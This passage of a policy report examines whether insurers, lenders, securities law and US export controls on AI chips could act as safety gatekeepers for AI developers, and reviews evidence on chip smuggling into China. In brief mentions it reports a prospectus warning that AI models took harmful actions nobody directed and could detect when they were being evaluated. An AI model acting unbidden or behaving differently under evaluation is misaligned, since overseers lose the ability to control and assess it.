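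This power works only at ports that choose to use it. By July 2026 the EU had barred more than 670 ships from its ports, but a tanker taking Russian crude to India doesn't need to visit an EU port. In April the EU sanctioned an oil terminal in Indonesia, its first Russia-related penalty on a seaport abroad. Governments can also stop ships at sea. On 11 April 2025 the Estonian navy seized the Kiwala, a tanker that claimed to be on Djibouti's register but had no valid flag, and Estonia released it 17 days later, according to the encyclopaedia article *Russian shadow fleet*. RUSI warns that acting against a ship openly flying the Russian flag is much riskier.

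The nearest equivalent to a port for AI is a data centre, because a developer has to train its model in one. An inspector there could count the chips and identify who was using them, but would still depend on somebody else's certificate for proof of safety testing.

### What insurers ask of AI companies

No known law requires a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe, so a developer that cannot get cover can still operate. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also said it might not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

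Many American insurers have prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from the technology, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions with regulators in 49 states, but few were in use. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

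Insurance that depends on a certificate comes closer to making an insurer a gatekeeper for safety than a blanket exclusion, which treats careful and careless companies alike. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, if they meet its AIUC-1 standard. Its first live policy went to ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents whose product had gone through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). In August, Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents, according to Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026). AIUC retests agents every three months, according to the auditing firm Schellman (2026).

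These announcements are advertising, and they show that a certificate can help a company get insurance, but not that certified agents cause fewer losses. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that one company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, while the customer decides which agent to submit. The company's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The certificate covers an agent that a business sells or uses, not the training of a frontier model.

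Policy terms can bind a company more firmly than a voluntary certificate. Underwriters now ask for evaluation results, records of bias tests, and model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. The insurance lawyer David Halbreich warns in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that a company's answers can become warranties, or contractual promises, which an insurer may use to deny a claim. Such a warranty requires only that the company described its precautions truthfully, not that they were adequate.

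Other terms mainly limit what the insurer might have to pay. Bloomberg Law describes some AI policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems their owner cannot explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could rule out most large models. In cyber insurance, a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), and some insurers exclude failures that hit many customers at once.

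Insurance can also affect how executives handle reports of safety problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could strengthen September's voluntary accord on internal controls, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. That would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from reporting it.

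### What lenders and stock markets ask

The reported conditions on Anthropic's loans are all financial. The interest margin on a $15 billion credit facility from a group of banks depends on the company's credit rating, ranging from 0.75 percentage points for an A rating to 1.25 for BBB−, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, an A rating would save it $75 million a year compared with BBB−. The banks would also give up their guarantees and claims on collateral if two of the three main agencies rated the company investment grade.

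A rating agency could account for safety indirectly by giving a lower rating to a developer that might cause a disaster, but the reported concerns are financial. Bond investors worry about Anthropic's profitability and its roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. When the agency KBRA rated some of the company's debt in June, it based the rating on revenue, adjusted operating income and internal forecasts, according to *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape.

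Banks could in principle make a safety audit a condition of Anthropic's next loan, but Anthropic would not have to accept it. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A smaller developer with little cash would have to take such a condition more seriously.

American securities law requires an AI developer that offers shares to the public to disclose its main risks, including safety risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, beginning with a warning that its models had already taken harmful actions that nobody had directed, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express'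 *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A draft of the filing said that models can sometimes detect when the company is evaluating them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

The securities regulator checks whether a company has disclosed its risks, not whether its product is safe enough to sell. A developer can therefore satisfy the rules by describing a danger it has not removed. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors reportedly still ordered about six times as many shares as were available, though they may have factored the risk into the price they were willing to pay.

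### Would they check for catastrophe?

An insurer's financial interest in preventing a disaster is limited to the most it could have to pay out. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Suppose a developer with a $50 million policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $100 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $50,000 a year, and everyone else's is about $100 million. A safety test that costs $1 million and halves the risk would save the insurer $25,000 and the public about $50 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. The insurer could require the developer to pay, but might then lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

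Short policies weaken the incentive further. Insurance for professional errors and directors' liability usually covers only claims made during the policy period, often a year. If a model trained in 2027 causes harm in 2029, an insurer that stopped covering the developer in 2028 will probably pay nothing. Insurers can also exclude very large risks without learning anything about a provider's safety tests, which is cheaper than investigating them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

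Lenders have more at stake. If the same disaster bankrupted a developer and wiped out $35 billion of loans, the lenders' expected loss would be $35 million a year, enough to justify paying for a thorough audit. But Broadcom, which earns money from Anthropic's chip purchases, backed most of the $35 billion chip deal, so most of those lenders have more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's models. thezvi notes that if AI killed everyone, the bonds would do no worse than the shares, so a higher interest rate cannot compensate a lender for that risk.

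Insurers have much better reason to check for smaller, more frequent failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives wrong answers or a coding agent that deletes files. Claims for these arrive soon and often enough for insurers to learn which tests predict them. A government could try to extend this to catastrophes by making developers carry far more insurance, as coastal states do for oil spills. But the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says that billions of dollars of cover is not available for these liabilities. Some in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses instead. Private insurers would then still have little at risk, and the government would have to set the safety conditions itself.

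## The rule now in force: US export controls on chips and rented computing

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" has required companies that sell AI chips to foreign data centres to find out who will use the chips. If a data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing, the seller, the data centre or both may need a government licence. No other known law goes as far in making chip sellers and compute providers gatekeepers. But the rule sorts customers by where they and their owners are headquartered, regardless of a developer's safety record.

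The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls on commercial technology, issued the rule as an interim final rule. This means it binds companies immediately, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

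BIS already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for" a company headquartered in China. That left open whether a Malaysian data centre could buy chips and rent them to a Chinese company, as many data centres in the region went on to do.

### When a seller needs a licence

Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the rule's main provisions. In plainer words, the seller needs a licence if all of these are true:

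1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre gives, or will give, computing to companies that have their headquarters in China, Macau or one of 21 other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
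4. These restricted companies get access to more than 12 million units of chip performance.
5. The seller knows this.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A seller therefore cannot escape the rule by avoiding certainty. BIS can also settle the question by notifying a particular company in writing that it needs a licence. It decides applications case by case.

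The second condition excludes every data centre in the United States. As National Law Review explains, the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in a US data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the 20,000 chips in the running example from an American data centre without triggering this control. The rule also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad, which the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would not have covered.

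### Twelve million TPP in chips

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, according to its manufacturer, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

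An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a restricted company crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with 758 of them, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 are enough. The table uses National Law Review's approximate figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
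| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low compared with those in AI safety rules. At the rate Heim and colleagues estimate, 758 H100s would need almost 20 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, and about two years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 20,000 chips in the running example have an aggregate TPP of about 317 million, 26 times the new threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

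TPP measures speed, whereas the thresholds in safety rules are based on the total computation used in training. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to as much aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, though the second customer can train a far larger model. A provider can easily check the limit from an inventory of chips and a list of customers, without estimating how heavily the chips are used. But as chips get faster, the same limit will cover smaller and smaller installations unless BIS raises it.

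### Which chips and customers to count

The rule adds up a customer's access to chips across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a Chinese company uses 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Bergen, and the two sites work as one system, its access comes to about 12.7 million TPP.

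According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not settle whether operators must combine the access of separate restricted customers, such as two unrelated Chinese companies using 400 chips each. If they must, a large data centre with many small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of those customers could train a significant model. Otherwise, a Chinese group might try to split its rentals among companies that look unrelated, so the operator would have to trace who owns them.

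The rule also covers computing that reaches a restricted company through someone else. Its preamble gives three cases: a data centre's customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. The third case could be very broad. For example, a Japanese developer might rent 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot that gets 2% of its use from Chinese-owned businesses. If the data centre operator counts only that share, the restricted companies have the equivalent of 20 chips. If it counts all the computing behind the service, they have nearly 16 million TPP and the arrangement needs a licence. Either way, the operator needs information about its customer's customers that ordinary rental contracts may not entitle it to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to amend their contracts, and that their customers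 will then have to amend their own terms of service.

A data centre can serve a restricted company without a licence if the chips run only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption applies however much computing the system uses. A Chinese video company could therefore keep renting thousands of chips to choose which clips to show people, but couldn't use them to generate clips. The same chips can do both, so the exemption depends on someone monitoring what the customer runs.

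### When missing information counts as knowledge

Chip sellers rarely deal with the companies that end up renting the chips. The rule therefore requires sellers to check the data centre's know-your-customer procedures, in particular whether they would reveal that a customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from a restricted country. American banks face a similar task in correspondent banking.

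If the data centre refuses to provide this information or doesn't have it, the seller faces a red flag, the export-control term for a warning sign. If the seller goes ahead without resolving it, the rule presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, and the seller has to prove that it did not. In the Norwegian example, if the operator says its customer list is confidential, the seller could ask for a description of the operator's ownership checks and evidence that it applies them, or for proof that no restricted company uses more than a few chips. If the operator still declines, the seller has to apply for a licence or abandon the sale.

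The chip rule reverses the incentive not to look that the Prodigy ruling created. It is also stricter than the oil price cap, which let insurers rely on a signed attestation. But it is vaguer about documents, because it requires "sufficient information" and the seller has to judge how much that is.

This uncertainty encourages operators to refuse more customers than the rule requires. A Norwegian start-up whose investors include a fund with unclear ownership might bring an operator little income and a lot of paperwork, and could endanger the operator's next delivery of chips. The operator might drop it. Banks may also press operators to turn such customers away. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells companies that finance, own or supply foreign data centres to check whether the rule affects their customer relationships. A lender that expects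 rent from Chinese customers to repay its loan has an obvious reason to ask what happens if the licence isn't granted.

### Later changes and the February deadline

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. Otherwise a data centre could pass the licence check at the time of sale and take on Chinese customers the following week. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from the Norwegian operator in March, for a total of 11.1 million TPP, and in June asks for another 100, which would bring the total to 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence before agreeing, even though it bought the chips lawfully and may have had no part in exporting them from the United States.

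To make sure operators know this, sellers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers that a later change to the restricted use will need permission and that they must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server. Export controls often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but that allowance doesn't apply when a company knows of the prohibited use.

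Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to comply. Those providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator whose application is still pending on that date would have to suspend the customer or risk its own supply of chips, so the number of customers who lose service may depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. The rule doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

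The threat of future restrictions matters because American courts can't easily reach many of these operators. The United States might struggle to collect a fine from a small company in Southeast Asia, but BIS can tell Nvidia to stop supplying it with chips. The threat is weaker against an operator that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

BIS now also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It thinks chips are most likely to be diverted in these countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports naming the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for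 transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Whether BIS has the authority

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS had published advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice.

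In May 2025, BIS said that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, but it did not yet ban the practice, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A seller that investigated the red flag and found an ordinary commercial customer could have gone ahead.

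BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could license remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations, as it does with exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. It had not become law by 18 November, and if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may find support, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

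The bill's history gives opponents of the rule a good argument, since BIS would hardly have needed Congress to grant a power it already had. BIS can answer that agencies often support legislation to confirm a disputed power, and that its rule controls chips rather than services. Export law has long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them. This answer is convincing for a new shipment, where the seller can ask about customers before shipping the chips. It is less convincing when the Norwegian operator rents another 100 chips to an existing customer. No chip moves or changes hands, and BIS is in practice restricting a foreign company's sale of a service.

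BIS also now says that its October 2023 rule already required a licence if a company headquartered in China was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that relied on the agency's published advice also have an obvious complaint about fairness.

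The 2023 test remains in force, and it covers different data centres from the new one. If a Chinese company uses 600 of a small site's 1,000 H100s, it has 60% of the computing but only 9.5 million TPP, so only the old test applies. If it uses 4,000 of a large site's 10,000 H100s, it has 40% of the computing and 63 million TPP, so only the new test applies.

### Conditions on chips sold to China

Chinese companies can still buy some advanced chips directly. In January 2026 BIS began considering, case by case, applications to sell them chips such as Nvidia's H200, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). The Chinese buyer must use rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A qualified independent laboratory must confirm the technical details of every shipment before it leaves the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and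 Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The laboratory review shows that the government is willing to make a sale depend on an independent technical test. But chips are much easier to test than developers. A laboratory can run a chip and compare its speed with a published limit, and a second laboratory should get the same result. A safety assessor has to decide which dangers to test for, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

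The condition on remote access is weaker because it relies on the buyer to enforce it. A Chinese data centre would have to turn away customers, possibly including Chinese military suppliers, on behalf of a foreign government. BIS could refuse the next licence if it learned of a violation, but it has few ways to detect one inside China.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November, before BIS released its rule, about its own condition that at least 51% of their business be non-Chinese. The condition is known from press reports rather than published terms, and it isn't clear how Nvidia checks it or what happens to operators that fall short.

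A 51% condition would help an operator pass the 2023 test, under which no Chinese company may be the main user, but it offers little protection under the new test. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,900 to a single Chinese company would meet Nvidia's reported condition, but that customer would have access to about 78 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. The condition therefore does not replace the licence check, and Nvidia, as a seller, still has to collect the information that BIS requires.

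### What it would take to test safety instead

Suppose three developers each ask the Norwegian operator for 20,000 H100s. The first is American and has never tested its models for dangerous abilities. The second has its headquarters in Beijing and has passed a thorough independent audit. The third is a French company that belongs to a Chinese group. The operator can serve the first without a licence under the new control, but needs one for the second and third. BIS reviews each case individually, so it could consider the second developer's audit, but nothing in the rule indicates that an audit would help.

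Some of the dangers that BIS cites would also concern a safety regulator. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disruption of the military balance. The location of a developer's headquarters may be a reasonable guide to whether a hostile government could direct it to cause such harms, but it doesn't indicate whether the developer might cause them by accident or release a model that criminals could use.

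The rule's foundry provisions already use something closer to a certificate. A foundry that makes certain advanced chips needs a licence to ship them to any destination, unless their designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. The foundry can look up or establish a designer's status without judging what its chips might do. Holland & Knight warn that designers based in some friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless the government has already approved them. A register of safe AI developers could cause the same disruption if the duty to check it began before the regulator had processed the first applications.

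To turn the data-centre control into a safety rule, the government would have to add a similar status for developers and require a licence for any customer without valid proof of compliance, whatever its nationality. It would also need a body to issue that proof, and it would have to raise the threshold well above 758 H100s, a level at which university laboratories and ordinary businesses would need safety certificates. A threshold of 20,000 H100s would cover far fewer customers.

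Nobody can yet say how well the rule works, because at the start of December 2026 it had been in force for less than two weeks, and operators with existing Chinese customers had until February to get licences. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which could help researchers compare rentals before and after the deadline. But declared Chinese rentals could fall because companies had lost access, moved to Chinese-made chips, rented in the United States or hidden their ownership. Even a clear success would show only that suppliers can keep computing from a category of customer. It would not show whether the threat of refusal makes developers run better safety tests, because no Chinese company can satisfy the rule by becoming safer. To learn that, researchers would need a rule that let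 developers regain access by running them.

The largest gap in export controls is that they do not apply to an American developer training in an American data centre, where a US safety rule would matter most. BIS could perhaps add safety conditions to the licences it gives foreign data centres, but that would risk another dispute over its authority. Congress would have to pass a separate law to cover domestic training.

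## The record of evasion under chip controls

The United States first banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how buyers evade the ban. Supply was unusually concentrated, with Nvidia holding an estimated 80 to 95% of the AI chip market in 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chinese companies still obtained Nvidia chips through resellers in third countries, and they also rented computing power abroad and turned to Chinese chips. The resellers were often companies that hid their real owners.

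### Resale through third countries

The largest known case concerns Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder and several other employees over the alleged sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that was passing them on to China. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, this amounts to about 80,000 chips. The indictment places only $510 million worth of servers in China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the total got there. Epoch AI treats the charges as unproven.

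Prosecutors also allege that the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A careful seller could have noticed this by comparing the orders with the intermediary's data-centre space. But the accused worked for the seller. A law that gives a company good reason to refuse a customer may not be enough if some of its staff want the sale.

A smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, has led to a guilty plea. According to the plea agreement, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In January 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers shipped to Malaysia. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in four American cases since 2025.

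### Front companies and hidden ownership

Reporters at The Information reconstructed one large order from interviews with smugglers, distributors and Nvidia employees. Grunewald and Fist recount that a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and a broker helped it set up a Malaysian company to hide that it was Chinese. The order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks and then went to China. A single inspection soon after delivery is therefore weak evidence of where chips will be a few months later.

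The best official record of possible hidden diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason for suspicion but does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of those chips having reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

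The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singapore's police, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026. The statement announced no charges.

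The "no sell" listing may not have covered the whole group. A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says Commerce had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. The Treasury had spent months pressing Commerce to blacklist the company, according to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*. If a supplier waits for an official listing before refusing a customer, disagreement among officials delays the refusal.

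Even an export licence doesn't guarantee where hardware ends up. In November 2026, a rack designed for 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in Shanghai, reportedly at a site linked to Megaspeed. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. Nobody has confirmed how it reached China, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

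### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them from Shenzhen without moving them across a border. Until November 2026 most of the industry believed this was lawful, so the evidence of it comes from press reports and trade figures rather than court cases. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably bound for China, but many stayed in the importing countries and served Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives examples, including the developer Moonshot's use of computing in Thailand and a lease between Tencent and Oracle.

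Now that the November 2026 rule restricts large rentals by Chinese companies, demand for the other routes could rise. In April 2026 some Chinese companies that could no longer afford smuggled servers were looking into rentals, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries a Reuters report. If rentals become scarce, some buyers may go back to smugglers.

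A data-centre operator can still close the account of a customer who rents chips, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip loses only Nvidia's service and support.

### Turning to Chinese chips

Even China's own AI chips depended partly on a foreign chokepoint. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC reportedly made 2 to 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Grunewald and Fist calculate that, if a quarter were lost in packaging, these could yield 750,000 to 1.125 million of the later Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. TSMC was under investigation over the work in 2025. On these figures, one failure of control at a foundry could have given China more chips than smugglers brought in over a year, although each was slower than Nvidia's best.

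Chinese developers preferred American chips when they could get them. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. At the time, the best banned chip was two to three times as fast for training as the best Chinese one. The market has since shifted, and in April 2026 Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market and its American rival AMD had 4%, leaving about 41% for other suppliers. Beijing has also helped Chinese chip makers by banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*. Training on Chinese chips still usually takes more time and engineering, as an analyst explains in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

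### How many chips got through

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They used press reports to estimate the number of sellers, each seller's annual sales and other quantities for two smuggling pathways, then combined the results, weighting each pathway by how likely they thought it was. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but some of the listings were probably fake.

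In April 2026, Epoch AI published a newer median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One faster chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were smuggled, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowers that figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by sales per seller. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

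Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that nobody has detected. Assuming all 282,000 alleged chips reached China, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators and reporters had found 80% of the smuggling, or 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI considered that range plausible and used a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect as those crimes.

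The sales method is no more precise. Its inputs for 2024 were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million, though the model would rarely combine such extremes.

The count of alleged chips also depends heavily on two cases. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total would fall by about two-fifths.

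The smuggling estimates from CNAS, Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI based its sales method on CNAS's work. All three leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Smuggling is a secondary source of computing power for China at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but at the top it supplies more than half, which would mean the ban on sales had done far less than its supporters hoped.

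### What the price gap measures

Prices are easier to observe than smuggled chips. In October 2026 a "rack" of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Downing traces both figures to the Financial Times, so their appearance in several outlets is not independent confirmation. The word "rack" is misleading, because a full rack holds 72 chips and these prices appear to be for servers with eight. The Financial Times used the word for an eight-chip server in 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* shows, and $600,000 is close to the American price Reuters' sources gave for an eight-chip B300 server.

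The Washington Post found similar prices at an electronics market in Shenzhen in November, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The table combines these reports with earlier ones. The American price for July 2025 is calculated from the reported 50% premium.

| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price in the US or internationally | Ratio |
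|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $280,000–330,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | B300 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | B300 | About $2.8 million | About $600,000 | 4.7 |
| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–7 |

A large price gap shows that the controls make chips scarce in China and risky to supply. If smugglers could bring in unlimited servers at little risk, competition would push the Chinese price down towards the American one, as it nearly did in late 2025. Reuters' sources linked the rise in early 2026 to the Supermicro prosecution, and sellers in Shenzhen blamed tighter American controls for the later rise. For a developer, the gap is like a heavy tax. The 20,000 chips in the running example, bought as B300s in 2,500 servers, would cost $1.5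 billion at the international price and $7 billion at the October price in China.

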